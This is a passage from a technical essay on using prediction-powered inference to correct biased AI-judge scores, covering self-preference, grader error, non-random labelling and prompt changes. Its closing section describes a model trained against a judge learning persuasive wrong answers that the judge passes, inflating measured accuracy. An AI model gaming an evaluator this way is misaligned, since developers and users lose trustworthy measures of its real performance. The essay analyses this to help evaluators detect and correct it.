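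As with exam accuracy, a correction measured before a model update would be wrong afterwards. If the update halved the harm rate to 1%, reusing the old correction would give an estimate of about 1.5%.

### Single verdicts and groups stay uncorrected

PPI corrects the overall average but does not change any individual verdict. In the difficulty example, 1,550 of the judge's 10,000 verdicts are wrong, and they remain wrong after the correction.

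The overall correction also leaves the average within each group wrong. Subtracting 0.097 from the raw judge average for hard answers gives 0.603, but the average human label is 0.40. For easy answers it gives 0.813, which is further from the correct 0.90 than the uncorrected 0.91. The two errors cancel only in the overall average, where 0.7 × 0.813 + 0.3 × 0.603 = 0.75. A developer who applied the overall correction to each group would report a gap of 21 percentage points between easy and hard questions, when the true gap is 50.

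To estimate the average for hard answers, the developer can apply PPI to those answers alone. The 90 or so labelled hard answers have an expected mean error of 0.30, and subtracting that from the judge's average of 0.70 for hard answers gives 0.40. Here the developer does need a definition of difficulty that they can apply to all 10,000 answers, because the calculation uses the judge's average over every hard answer. The definition can be crude, since the estimate is unbiased for whichever group the definition selects. The estimate is less precise than the overall one because it uses about 90 labels instead of 300.

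*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) has the more ambitious aim of making the average error small in many groups at once. It uses human labels to adjust a judge's confidence when the judge chooses between two answers. Groups might be defined by which answer is longer, which comes first, or whether one comes from the judge's own model family. The paper proves that the adjustment can also limit bias in groups that nobody has specified, if the judge's errors in those groups follow a pattern that is visible in a numerical representation of the text. It also constructs cases in which a judge is perfectly calibrated overall but biased within a group. PPI needs no such condition on the errors because it guarantees only that the overall average is unbiased.

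A developer might instead want to know which individual verdicts to trust. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) computes a risk score for each item from how a panel of judges behaves, without human labels. On questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, the majority vote of 17 judges was wrong on 23% of items. In the half with the lowest risk scores, it was wrong on 6%, which implies an error rate of about 40% in the other half. A developer could sensibly use such scores to send mainly the risky items to human graders, but the labelled items would then no longer be a simple random sample, and the plain PPI formula would be biased.

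### When humans make mistakes on the same items

Suppose that in the difficulty example 75% of the answers are correct, but the human graders wrongly pass 10% of the hard ones. The average human label then rises from 0.40 to 0.50 on hard answers and from 0.75 to 0.78 over all answers. The raw judge average is still 0.847, but the judge's measured error on hard answers falls from 0.30 to 0.20. The expected rectifier therefore falls from 0.097 to 0.067, and the PPI estimate centres on 0.847 − 0.067 = 0.78. This is unbiased for the average human label, but it overstates the model's accuracy by 0.03, the human graders' average error.

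The size of this bias does not depend on whether the humans and the judge make their mistakes on the same answers. The humans wrongly pass 300 hard answers and the judge wrongly passes 1,050. If the judge's 1,050 include all 300 of the humans', the two disagree on 900 of the 3,000 hard answers. If the two sets don't overlap, the humans and the judge disagree on 1,500. Either way, the judge passes 600 more hard answers than the humans, so PPI subtracts the same amount. But the judge that shares the humans' mistakes looks more accurate, so a developer who picks judges by their agreement with human graders would choose it. Because its measured errors are fewer, its confidence interval is also narrower around the same wrong value.

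There are reasons to expect AI judges and human graders to make some of the same mistakes. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) points out that judges fine-tuned on human evaluations inherit the biases in those evaluations. A faulty answer key could also mislead both. Krumdick and colleagues reviewed 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for the widely used MT-Bench benchmark and found that 15 were wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning. When they gave judges deliberately wrong references, the judges marked many correct answers wrong, and human graders who relied on the same references might do so too. It is less clear how often difficulty itself causes shared errors. *QuArch* (2025), a benchmark on computer architecture, leaves to future work the question of whether harder questions are also harder for AI judges and humans to grade.

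Human experts disagree with one another. In the data of Krumdick and colleagues, all three annotations agreed on a clear verdict for only 54% of answers. For 14%, the annotators reached no consensus or agreed that they were not sure, and the researchers left these answers out. Leaving them out is reasonable in a test of judges, but a developer who drops such items from an evaluation restricts the target population to items that humans can agree on, which are probably easier. In *LEXam* (2025), three legal experts scored 50 answers to law exam questions from 0 to 10, and their scores differed by 1.95 points on average.

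Disagreement alone does not imply bias. If graders score a point too high as often as a point too low, the average human label stays right and the estimate only becomes noisier. With yes/no labels for something rare, however, even occasional errors push the average in one direction. In the harm example, suppose the human graders miss 5% of the harmful conversations and mark 1% of the harmless ones as harmful. They are right about 99% of the time, but their average label is 0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0288. The PPI estimate therefore centres on 0.0288 instead of 0.020, which is 44% too high.

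Some questions have no single right label. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, observe that PPI takes one human rating per item as the truth, and they doubt that PPI is reliable when people can reasonably disagree, for instance about whether a comment is toxic. They distinguish real differences of interpretation from lapses of attention, and both from the effect of forcing a rater to choose "yes" or "no" when either seems defensible. When they tested five commercial models as toxicity judges, the judge they selected by the usual validation method performed 34% worse than the one they selected by taking such disagreement into account.

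Suppose one comment in ten strikes 40% of people as toxic, and nobody objects to the others. If one randomly chosen person rates each comment, the average human label is 0.04. If "toxic" means that most people object, the rate is 0, and if it means that at least 30% object, the rate is 0.10. PPI with one rater per comment is unbiased for 0.04. To estimate either of the other rates, a developer needs enough raters on each labelled comment to tell whether it meets the cutoff, and must use that yes/no result as the human label. The objection of Guerdan and colleagues is therefore about what the human label should be, and it applies equally to an average of human ratings with no AI judge.

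## Errors that depend on which model wrote the answer

AI judges often favour answers from their own model or a related one. This bias is hard to measure, because a judge that ranks its own answers first may have written the best ones. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model wrote them. Claude Opus 5 placed its own answer above 99.4% of the competing ones, but the other judges also tended to rank its answers first, so most of that figure reflects the quality of its answers.

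To control for answer quality, Ansari and colleagues compared the rank each answer received from the model that wrote it with the average rank it received from the other seven. On average, models ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other models did, with gaps ranging from 0.32 places (Qwen 3.8 27B) to 2.94 places (GPT-5.6 Sol) across the eight models. Qwen 3.8 27B wrote the weakest answers and ranked them above only 18.8% of competitors, so its win rate alone would have hidden its bias. The comparison shows that judges disagree about the same answer, but not which of them is right. Doctors have not finished reviewing the answers, so some of the gap may be the other judges' error.

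Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found the same problem with model families. They had judges from four families of open-weight models choose between pairs of answers, and no judge graded its own answers. When they compared different judges on the same family's answers, the Qwen and Yi judges each favored their own family by 7.6 percentage points. Qwen's answers won 62.0% of the time with the Qwen judge and 54.4% with the others, while Yi's won 49.7% with the Yi judge and 42.1% with the others. A common measure, which compares how often a judge picks its own family's answers with how often it picks the others', put the Qwen judge's bias at 16 points and made the Yi judge look neutral, because Qwen's answers were the strongest of the four and Yi's were the weakest. Comparing judges on the same answers gave an average bias of 6.7 points across all four families,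 which did not shrink when the researchers controlled for human preferences on a subset of the pairs.

Some apparent favouritism comes from a judge's inability to recognise wrong answers. A judge that got a question wrong may not detect the error in its own answer, and might miss it just as easily in another model's. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by taking cases where the judge's own answer was the worse one and replacing it with another model's equally bad answer. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded this control. On MMLU questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average of 35.5% of its vote, only 0.3 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Qwen2.5 72B gave its own 62.0%, a difference of 19.3 points, although this rests on just 50 questions. Favouritism therefore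 seems to be real in some models but much smaller than earlier studies implied.

Hiding the names of the models that wrote the answers did not reduce self-preference in Ansari and colleagues' study. Self-preference was 1.24 places with the names hidden and 1.15 on the same questions with them revealed, which suggests that the judges mostly respond to style or content. Labels did matter in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which used a task with no correct answer, in which models made selections instead of writing text. Self-preference disappeared when the judges did not know which model had made each selection. When selections were labelled, judges gave higher scores to those labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another's, regardless of which model had made them.

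All of these studies need a stand-in for an answer's true quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), for example, uses a panel of three other language models and acknowledges that more capable models might give more accurate measurements. PPI uses human labels instead and subtracts the judge's average error, whatever its cause, but the developer needs to measure that error on answers from the model being evaluated.

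### One correction for two models

Suppose models A and B each answer the same 10,000 questions, and human graders would pass 60% of each model's answers. The judge passes 70% of A's answers and 58% of B's. The developer has human labels for a random sample with equal numbers of answers from each model.

| | Model A | Model B | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human label | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
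| Raw judge average | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Mean judge error | +0.10 | −0.02 | +0.04 |
| After one pooled rectifier | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| After a rectifier per model | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The expected pooled rectifier is +0.04, and subtracting it from the joint average of 0.64 gives the correct 0.60. But subtracting it from each model's average gives 0.66 and 0.54. The false gap of 0.12 remains, because subtracting the same number from both scores doesn't change their difference. A leaderboard that applies one pooled rectifier to every model therefore has the same order and gaps as the uncorrected leaderboard.

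PPI is unbiased for the population the labels came from. The pooled labels are a random sample of both models' answers, so they correct the joint average but not anything narrower, such as one model's average. Each quantity the developer wants to report needs its own random labels.

The developer can use the same set of labels to estimate the joint average and each model's average. If 300 labels include 150 random answers from each of two models, all 300 go into the joint estimate and each set of 150 goes into that model's estimate. With 150 labels, a model's estimated rectifier has a standard deviation about 1.4 times as large as it would with 300.

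A developer needs a separate rectifier for each model version even if the judge treats every model's answers alike. When the exam model improved from 0.70 to 0.80, the judge's raw scores rose by only 5.5 points, and subtracting one pooled rectifier from both versions' scores would not change that gain. A later section covers Fiedler's comparison of shared and per-model labels on real models.

### Estimating the difference directly

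Often the developer mainly wants to know how much better one model is than the other. Writing f and e with the model's name, the estimate is

estimated difference = (average of f_A − average of f_B over all prompts) − (average of e_A − average of e_B over the labelled answers).

In the example, the estimate's expected value is (0.70 − 0.58) − (0.10 − (−0.02)) = 0.12 − 0.12 = 0. The estimate is one model's PPI estimate minus the other's, so it is unbiased by linearity of expectation. The developer can label A's and B's answers to different random sets of prompts or to the same random set.

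The choice affects the variance. With n labelled answers per model and separate sets of prompts, the variance of the estimated difference is about (Var(e_A) + Var(e_B))/n, when the judge has scored every answer and n is a small share of the total. With the same prompts for both models, it is about

(Var(e_A) + Var(e_B) − 2 Cov(e_A, e_B))/n.

The covariance is positive if the judge tends to make the same kind of mistake on both answers to a prompt. This is plausible when a question is too hard for the judge or when both models make the same convincing error. The shared part of the error then cancels in the subtraction.

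For example, suppose the judge wrongly passes 14% of model A's answers and wrongly fails 4%, while for model B it wrongly passes 6% and wrongly fails 8%. These rates give the mean errors in the table, with variances of about 0.17 for A and 0.14 for B. With 150 labels per model on separate prompts, the estimated difference has a standard deviation of about 4.5 percentage points. If the errors on the two answers to a prompt have a correlation of 0.4, labelling both models' answers to the same 150 prompts reduces the standard deviation to about 3.5 points. Getting the same precision from separate prompts would take about 250 labels per model.

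Pairing would increase the variance if the errors were negatively correlated, for instance if a judge that saw both answers at once tended to raise one score when it lowered the other. Pairing would not cause bias whether or not the errors were negatively correlated.

### From averages to rankings

*AutoEval Done Right* (2024) uses PPI to rank computer-vision models, language models, and models that predict protein fitness. When each model has its own average score, such as accuracy, the method uses PPI to estimate each score and ranks the models by these estimates.

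The language models come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Different models face different opponents, so a plain win rate would favour those with weak opponents. The usual solution is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every language model a strength s and sets the probability that A beats B to 1/(1 + exp(s_B − s_A)). Fitting it to human votes means choosing the strengths so that each language model's expected number of wins, given its opponents, equals its actual number.

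With PPI, the developer has an AI judge's verdict on every comparison but human votes on only a random sample. To correct a model's win count, the developer calculates how many more wins the judge gave it than the humans did in the labelled sample, scales that excess up to the full set, and subtracts it from the judge's count. Each model's correction is therefore based on its own comparisons, which avoids the problem with a pooled rectifier.

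Suppose the judge prefers A to B in 70% of 5,000 comparisons. In the 200 that people also voted on, the judge prefers A in 69% and people prefer A in 57%. Subtracting this 12-point difference from 70% gives a corrected win rate of 58%. The estimated difference in strength is then ln(0.58/0.42), or about 0.32. The judge's verdicts alone would give ln(0.70/0.30), or about 0.85.

*AutoEval Done Right* describes its algorithms as unbiased. With the plain PPI formula, the win rate estimate is exactly unbiased, but the strength estimate is consistent but not unbiased because it involves a logarithm.

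Even when each model's estimate is unbiased, the highest estimate in a ranking tends to be too high, because picking the highest favors estimates with upward errors. If ten equally good models have independent estimates with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the highest will be nearly four points too high on average. A developer who announces a winner therefore needs intervals for the differences between models as well as a ranking.

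### When each model has few labels

Using a separate rectifier for each model leaves few labels per model. With 300 labels and 20 models, each model has 15, and the estimate for a model like A would have a standard deviation of more than 10 percentage points. Borrowing labels from the other models could reduce this. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, 2026) examines ways to do so, treating each model or question under study as a task.

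Averaging the rectifiers across tasks causes bias when the judge's average error differs between tasks, as in the table above. Emmenegger and colleagues show that subtracting the pooled rectifier first, then correcting what remains with the model's own labels, does not improve the estimate, because the pooled rectifier cancels. For model A, the pooled step gives 0.66 and the remaining error is 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.06, so the estimate is still 0.60, with the same noise.

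Their own method uses the other tasks' labels to improve the judge's scores before the correction. It fits a curve that translates judge scores into expected human labels, applies it to the judge's scores on the target task, and then computes the rectifier for the translated scores from the target task's own labels. If the judge behaves differently on the target task, the curve will fit poorly and the estimate will be less precise, but it will still be unbiased because the developer fixed the curve without looking at the target task's labels. If the developer also uses paired labelling, so that every model has labels on the same prompts, the curve depends on which prompts the developer drew, and the estimate is no longer exactly unbiased.

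The method assumes that the tasks share a curved relationship between judge scores and human labels. PPI++, which a later section covers, already multiplies the judge's scores by the best single factor, and Emmenegger and colleagues prove that translating the scores along a straight line adds nothing to this in large samples. Translating pass/fail verdicts therefore cannot help, because a verdict has only two possible values and a straight line can pass through any two points. Only judges that give graded scores, such as marks out of ten, can benefit.

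To test the method against a known truth, Emmenegger and colleagues treated GPT-5 mini's scores as the human labels and GPT-4o mini as the judge. The method gave smaller errors and narrower intervals than PPI++. They also collected 14,400 human annotations to measure whether language models answered election questions differently when told a user's race or party. Across 72 tasks with 40 labelled pairs of answers each, the method's intervals were narrower than those of ordinary PPI. Nobody knows the true values in that study, so it can't show whether the intervals contained them. A variant of the method mixes in a curve fitted to the target task's own labels, which offers protection when the other tasks are very different from the target but needs more labels to work well.

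Other methods give weaker guarantees. Shrinkage pulls the tasks' estimates towards a common value or pattern, which can reduce the average error over all tasks. Emmenegger and colleagues warn that it can also invalidate the interval for any one task. A developer could instead share labels within a model family. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* proves a tighter limit on the bias in a group if the developer names the group in advance, which is easy to do for a model family. The judge could still make different errors on answers from two models in the same family.

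*Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) estimates a new model's score before anyone has labelled its answers. It uses the differences between the judge's and human results for earlier models to build an interval for the new one. Suppose the judge's errors on 90% of earlier models fell between −0.03 and +0.11. A new model with a raw judge average of 0.70 would get an interval of roughly 0.59 to 0.73, and scoring more of its answers would not make this much narrower. The paper applies the method to 73 models from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena).

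This assumes that the new model is exchangeable with the earlier ones, meaning that its judge error is like another draw from the same collection. That would be doubtful if the new model were the first from the judge's own family, or if its developer had trained it to score well with that judge. Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers the share of models whose intervals contain the true value, not each model separately. The method could give a sensible first estimate in the days after a release, while human votes come in, but ranking models with similar scores should wait until the new model has its own labels.

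### A false finding despite substantial agreement

The same problem arises when comparing other groups, such as essay topics. Arawjo (2026) demonstrates this in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, using 860 real essays by US students learning English. He imagines a researcher who wants to know whether writing quality differs between four essay topics. The researcher averages the scores of six AI judges from different providers, and two people also grade 30 random essays per topic to check those scores. Agreement between the judges and the people is 0.66 on a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more. Researchers conventionally call this level "substantial".

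The researcher then runs a standard test on the judges' scores alone and gets a p-value of 0.00019, so differences this large would almost never occur by chance if the topics were really equal. But the corpus has human grades for all 860 essays, and the same comparison on those grades gives a p-value of 0.47, which is no good evidence of a difference. When Arawjo corrects the test with PPI, using the 30 labels per topic, the p-value is 0.31.

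The judges' errors depended on the essay's topic. On a scale from 1 to 5, they scored essays on "Being busy" an average of 0.15 points higher than the human graders did, and essays on "Distance learning" 0.06 points lower. This creates a false gap of 0.21 points between these topics, while the true averages of all four topics lie within 0.09 points of one another. Arawjo does not establish why the judges treated these topics differently.

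Agreement can still be high because kappa mostly reflects how well the judges tell good essays from bad ones, and a shift of 0.15 points barely affects that. The same shift matters much more for an average over many essays. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.6, for example, the difference between two averages of 200 essays would have a standard deviation of only 0.06, so a false gap of 0.21 would look like overwhelming evidence of a real difference. Using six judges did not help because their errors on each topic did not cancel. A pooled rectifier would not have helped either, since it would have shifted all four topics equally. The correction worked because each topic had its own labeled random sample.

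Arawjo repeated the analysis with 300 random draws of the essays for human grading. The typical agreement was 0.63, still "substantial". The test on the judges' scores gave the same false finding every time because it doesn't use the human labels. The PPI test found a difference in 15 of the 300 draws, or 5%, the false alarm rate it is meant to allow.

Errors that differ between groups can also hide a real improvement. In a second demonstration, with artificial data, Arawjo compares two versions of a prompt for writing feedback, one of which produces plainer, shorter text. The plainer version is actually better by 1.5 points out of 25, but the judge gives longer text higher scores, so its raw scores place the plainer version 0.08 points behind. With 15 human labels per version, the PPI estimate is that the plainer version is 1.43 points ahead, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. Over 60 random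 draws, the average estimated gain was 0.24 points using the judge's scores alone and 1.46 points after correction.

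## Drawing human labels at random from what is being evaluated

Arawjo's correction relied on a random sample of essays from each topic. If the sample isn't random, the judge's errors on the essays people labeled may not represent its errors on the rest. Subtracting the sample's average error can then leave some of the bias in place or add more.

### The condition

The plain PPI formula is unbiased when all of the following hold:

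1. Every item has the same chance of getting a human label, whatever its content, its judge score or the label a human would give it.
2. The labelled items and the items in the raw judge average come from the same target population.
3. The same judge, with the same prompt and settings, scores both, and nobody has used these labels to build, adjust or choose that judge.

A developer who picks n of the N items with a random number generator meets the first requirement. *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) states that, under such a draw, whether an item is labelled is statistically independent of both the item and its label. The estimate is unbiased as long as every item has the same chance of being labelled, even if items aren't drawn separately. For example, if the 10,000 exam answers are in 100 batches of 100, a developer could pick three whole batches at random.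 Each answer would have a 3% chance of being labelled, so the estimate would still be unbiased, but the usual confidence interval could be too narrow because answers in the same batch may resemble each other.

Song and colleagues add that the predictor needs complete inputs for every item. With an AI judge, the likely problem is a reply with no usable verdict. Dropping the items that get such replies changes the target population. A fixed rule, such as counting these replies as fails, keeps the items in, and PPI corrects any error the rule causes.

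Sources disagree about how strict the third requirement should be. Song and colleagues ask for a model whose training data overlaps with neither the labelled nor the unlabelled items. That is safe, but stricter than necessary for estimating an average. *Causal inference with misspecified exposure mappings* (2021) studies the same estimator in randomised experiments and proves that it is unbiased if the predictions are independent of the random assignment. For human labels, this means that the judge must not depend on which items are drawn. Suppose the judge memorised the correct verdicts on 1,000 of the 10,000 answers in training. It makes no errors on those 1,000, but they are as likely to be sampled as the rest, so the sample still gives an unbiased estimate of the judge's average error.

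Memorisation does cause bias when the memorised items are the labelled ones. For example, a developer could measure the judge's error using human labels from a public benchmark that was in the judge's training data, then apply the result to new private questions. The measured error would be too small. Song and colleagues warn that the training data of large language models is often undisclosed, so an evaluator may be unable to rule this out.

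### The size of the bias

Let π be each item's chance of getting a human label, which may now differ between items. If the developer always collects n labels, the chances add up to n, and the expected average error on the labelled items is

(average of π × e) / (average of π).

The covariance of π and e is the average of π × e minus the product of their averages. The expected labelled error is therefore the true average error plus Cov(π, e)/(average of π). PPI subtracts this from the raw judge average, which gives

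expected PPI estimate − truth = −Cov(π, e) / (average of π).

This is a close approximation when the number of labels varies from draw to draw. The minus sign is there because a developer who mostly labels items the judge scores too high will subtract too much.

If every item has the same chance π of getting a human label, the covariance of π with any other quantity is zero, however strongly the judge's errors correlate with difficulty, harmfulness or authorship. A correlation between error and difficulty biases the estimate only when labelling also depends on difficulty. The average of the human labels alone has a bias of +Cov(π, Y)/(average of π), which depends on whether π correlates with the human label Y, not on the judge.

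The earlier difficulty example had 7,000 easy answers with a mean judge error of 0.01 and 3,000 hard ones with a mean judge error of 0.30. The true average was 0.75, and the raw judge average was 0.847. The table gives the expected results for different ways of choosing which answers to label.

| Labelled answers | Human-only average | Mean judge error | PPI estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random (30% hard) | 0.750 | 0.097 | 0.750 |
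| Half easy, half hard | 0.650 | 0.155 | 0.692 |
| Easy only | 0.900 | 0.010 | 0.837 |
| Hard only | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.547 |

With 150 labels from each group, π is about 0.021 for an easy answer and 0.05 for a hard one, and its average is 0.03. The covariance of π and e is 0.00174. Dividing it by the average of π gives a bias of 0.058, the amount by which 0.692 falls below 0.75. Collecting 3,000 labels in the same proportions would multiply both the covariance and the average of π by ten, so the bias would stay the same while the interval narrowed around the wrong value.

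In all three non-random rows, PPI is closer to the truth than the human-only average. The judge passes fewer hard answers than easy ones, so PPI can use its scores to partly correct for the wrong mixture in the labelled sample. With a perfect judge, PPI would be right under any labelling scheme. But PPI can do worse than the labels alone. Suppose half of all answers are long and half short, and 70% are correct in both groups. The judge's mean error is 0.20 on long answers and zero on short ones. If people label only long answers, the human-only average is still right at 0.70, but PPI subtracts 0.20 from the judge's average of 0.80 over all answers and gives 0.60.

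A very weak link between labelling and error is enough to do damage. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) reviews an identity that Meng published in 2018, which gives the exact error of a sample average in any one draw:

error = ρ × √((1 − s)/s) × σ.

Here s is the share of the population in the sample, σ is the standard deviation of the quantity, and ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between that quantity and being in the sample. For the judge's errors in the difficulty example, s is 0.03 and σ is about 0.38, so the labelled average misses the true average error by about 2.17 × ρ. The half-and-half scheme corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.027. A random draw from 10,000 items also produces a correlation, typically about 0.01 in size, but it is as likely to be negative as positive. *Sampling techniques for big data analysis in finite population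 inference* (2018) shows that its expected value is zero when every item has the same chance of selection.

### Reviewing only what the judge flags

A safety team may want people to review only the conversations that the judge flags, since almost all the others are harmless. In the earlier harm example, 2,000 of 100,000 conversations were harmful, and the judge flagged 1,000 of these along with 196 harmless ones. Reviewers who read all 1,196 flagged conversations would reject the 196 false alarms and confirm the 1,000 harmful ones. Even if they made no mistakes, the team would report a harm rate of 0.010 instead of the true 0.020, because the reviewers would never see the other 1,000 harmful conversations.

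Putting these labels into the PPI formula gives an even worse estimate. The judge's average error on the flagged conversations is 196/1,196, or 0.164, and subtracting that from the raw judge average of 0.012 gives −0.152. The team can at least tell that this is a mistake because the value is impossible, whereas 0.010 looks reasonable.

The flagged-only rate can also fall over time when the true rate has not changed. If a model update left the true rate at 0.020 but shifted the harm into forms that the judge misses 75% of the time, the flagged-only rate would fall from 0.010 to 0.005, and the update would appear to have reduced harm.

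Weighting can't correct this sample, because the 98,804 unflagged conversations had no chance of being read. Song and colleagues call this a violation of positivity, the requirement that every kind of item has some chance of being labeled. The team has to read some unflagged conversations too. About 1% of them are harmful, so a random 1,000 would contain about ten harmful ones. If the team reads flagged and unflagged conversations at different rates, it needs the weighted formula in the next section.

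Some researchers also depart from random labelling on purpose. *Metric Match* (2026) notes that studies usually correct a judge's bias with a random subset of items, but a few choose items where models are uncertain. The judge probably makes more mistakes on such items. If most of those mistakes are wrong passes, the plain formula will subtract too much.

### Items that annotators skip

A randomly drawn sample can stop being random if some of its answers never get labelled. Suppose the developer sends 300 random answers from the difficulty example to human graders, who skip a third of the 90 hard ones because they find them unclear. On the remaining 270, the judge's expected mean error is about 0.074 instead of 0.097. The PPI estimate then centres on 0.773, and the human-only average on 0.789. This assumes the judge's errors are as common on the skipped hard answers as on the graded ones.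 If the graders skip the answers that also confuse the judge, the bias will be larger.

The developer can bound the effect of the skipped items because each missing label is either 0 or 1 and the judge's scores on those items are known. The expected estimate would be 0.71 if all 30 were filled in as incorrect and 0.81 if all 30 were filled in as correct. These bounds hold whatever the reason for skipping, but they are wide, so it is usually better to send the skipped items to a more senior grader. Replacing them with easier items would not reduce the problem and would make it harder to notice.

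Song and colleagues tested what happens when labelling depends on the outcome. Using 46,418 records of house prices, with predictions made from satellite images, they estimated how price varies with income, night-time light and road length. When they labelled 1,000 random records, PPI was essentially unbiased and gave narrower intervals than the labels alone. They then made records priced above a cutoff more likely to be labelled, by a factor of 2, 5 or 10. With the cutoff at the 60th percentile and a factor of 5, about three quarters of the labels would come from the most expensive 40% of records.

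Song and colleagues got biased estimates from the labels alone and from all five versions of PPI they tried. The bias generally grew with the factor, though moving the cutoff from the 60th to the 80th percentile had no clear effect. Some estimates were close to the true value, which they attributed to coincidence. PPI was unlikely to remove the bias because the prediction errors probably depended on price too. Salerno and colleagues explain that models trained to minimise squared error tend to underestimate large values and overestimate small ones. Predictions for expensive homes would then be too low on average, and a labelled set full of those homes would misstate the error for the rest.

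### Old labels and a changed judge

Labels from an earlier period break the second requirement, even if they were a random sample at the time. Angelopoulos and colleagues faced this problem when they estimated what share of the organic matter in underwater images from 2014 was plankton. They used 421,238 images from 2013 as the labelled set and treated 329,832 from 2014 as unlabelled, although they had human labels for both years and could check the result. The share of plankton had changed between the years, so they replaced the ordinary formula with a correction that assumes the classifier's error rates on plankton and on other matter had stayed the same. The resulting interval contained the true value. A later section examines that assumption for labels borrowed from another model.

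Mozer points out that the unlabelled pool is often a convenience sample or a stream that keeps growing, and asks whether it still represents the same population as the labelled items. Labelling the same number of items each week can make the two differ. Suppose a team labels 100 random conversations a week. The first week has 10,000 conversations with a mean judge error of 0.02, and the second has 20,000 with a mean error of 0.08. The 200 labelled conversations have an expected mean error of 0.05, but the mean over all 30,000 is 0.06. Labelling 1% of each week's conversations would avoid the problem.

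A change to the judge's prompt can also make an old rectifier useless. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B judge a fixed set of answers to questions about videos, and changed only the four graded examples in its prompt. On 200 answers from one dataset, the human consensus accepted 56.5%. With two accepted and two rejected examples, the judge accepted about 55%. With three accepted and one rejected, it accepted 86.0%, wrongly passing 66 answers and wrongly failing seven. On a second dataset, the same change raised the judge's acceptance rate to 83.0%, while humans accepted 63.5%.

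The opposite imbalance, one accepted example and three rejected ones, produced no matching drop. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already tended to accept answers and that more accepted examples strengthened this tendency, but they did not measure this directly. They also tested only one set with three accepted examples, and its mix of question types differed from the others, so the cause of the change is less certain than its size. Another language model settled the 30 or so disagreements between the two annotators on each dataset, so the human consensus was not purely human.

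The cause of the judge's errors doesn't matter for PPI. With one of the balanced prompts, the mean judge error on the first dataset was −0.010. A developer who kept that rectifier after switching to the prompt with three accepted examples would report 0.86 + 0.01 = 0.87, when the human figure was 0.565. The answers have not changed, so the human labels are still valid, and the developer only has to run the new judge on the labelled answers and recompute its errors. The new mean error is +0.295, which gives a corrected estimate of 0.86 − 0.295 = 0.565.

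### Using the labels to tune the judge

The old labels give a biased correction if the developer also used them to choose the new prompt. Suppose the twenty prompts in the earlier example all have a true mean judge error of 0.085 on the exam answers. On the 300 labelled answers, their measured errors scatter around 0.085 by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.015. If the scatter is independent and roughly normal, the lowest of the twenty will on average be about 0.028 too low. A developer who picks that prompt and subtracts its measured error will get about 0.728 instead of 0.70.

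Song and colleagues measured a stronger form of this in the housing data by training the prediction model on the labels. They used 1,000 labelled records for PPI and trained the model either on a separate set of varying size or on that set plus the 1,000 records. They repeated this 200 times and counted how often the 90% intervals for the regression's intercept and three slopes contained the true value.

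| Size of separate training set | Reused records as a share of training data | Coverage with reuse | Coverage without reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 | 4% | 92–93% | 92–95% |
| 4,600 | 18% | 70–93% | 90–94% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 47–88% | 89–97% |

Reuse did no visible harm when the 1,000 records were a small part of the training data. When they made up half of it, the interval for the income slope was less than a third as wide as without reuse, and it contained the truth only 51% of the time. The model had fitted those records too closely, so its errors on them were smaller and less varied than its errors elsewhere. We can't tell from coverage and width how much of the failure came from a shifted centre and how much from understated noise. Choosing between a few prompts gives far less room to fit the labels than training a model does, so I expect the damage to be smaller, but the twenty-prompt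 example shows that it isn't always negligible.

*BiasTrace* (2026), a study of biased reasoning in language models, compared judges and prompts on 21 human-annotated items and kept 86 others for the final test, so no item was used both to choose a judge and to test it. A comparison on only 21 items may not find the best judge. With PPI, a poor choice would only make the estimate less precise, because the other 86 items would still give an unbiased measure of the chosen judge's error.

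### Training a model against the judge

Developers can also use an AI judge's scores to train the model under evaluation. The model then learns to produce answers that the judge passes, which may include wrong answers with features that the judge scores highly. Any human labels collected before this training are for answers that the model no longer gives.

In the exam example, the model was right 70% of the time, and the judge passed 95% of correct answers and 40% of incorrect ones. Suppose that training against the judge raises the true accuracy to 72%, but that the judge now passes 80% of the incorrect answers because they are more persuasive. The raw judge average rises from 0.785 to

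0.72 × 0.95 + 0.28 × 0.80 = 0.908.

Subtracting the old rectifier of 0.085 from the judge's mean score of 0.908 gives 0.823, so the developer sees a gain of twelve points when the real gain is two. The estimate is too high because the judge's mean error has grown to 0.188. If humans label a new random sample of the trained model's answers, the estimated rectifier centres on 0.188, and the PPI estimate centres on 0.908 − 0.188 = 0.72.

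The estimate therefore stays unbiased even if the developer deliberately optimises the model against the judge, provided that the human labels are collected afterwards. Each further round of training needs a new set of labels. New labels are also needed if the developer doesn't change the model but has it write several answers to each question and keeps the one with the highest judge score. The kept answers are a different population from the model's ordinary answers and contain more of the errors that raise the judge's score.

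### Checking and documenting the draw

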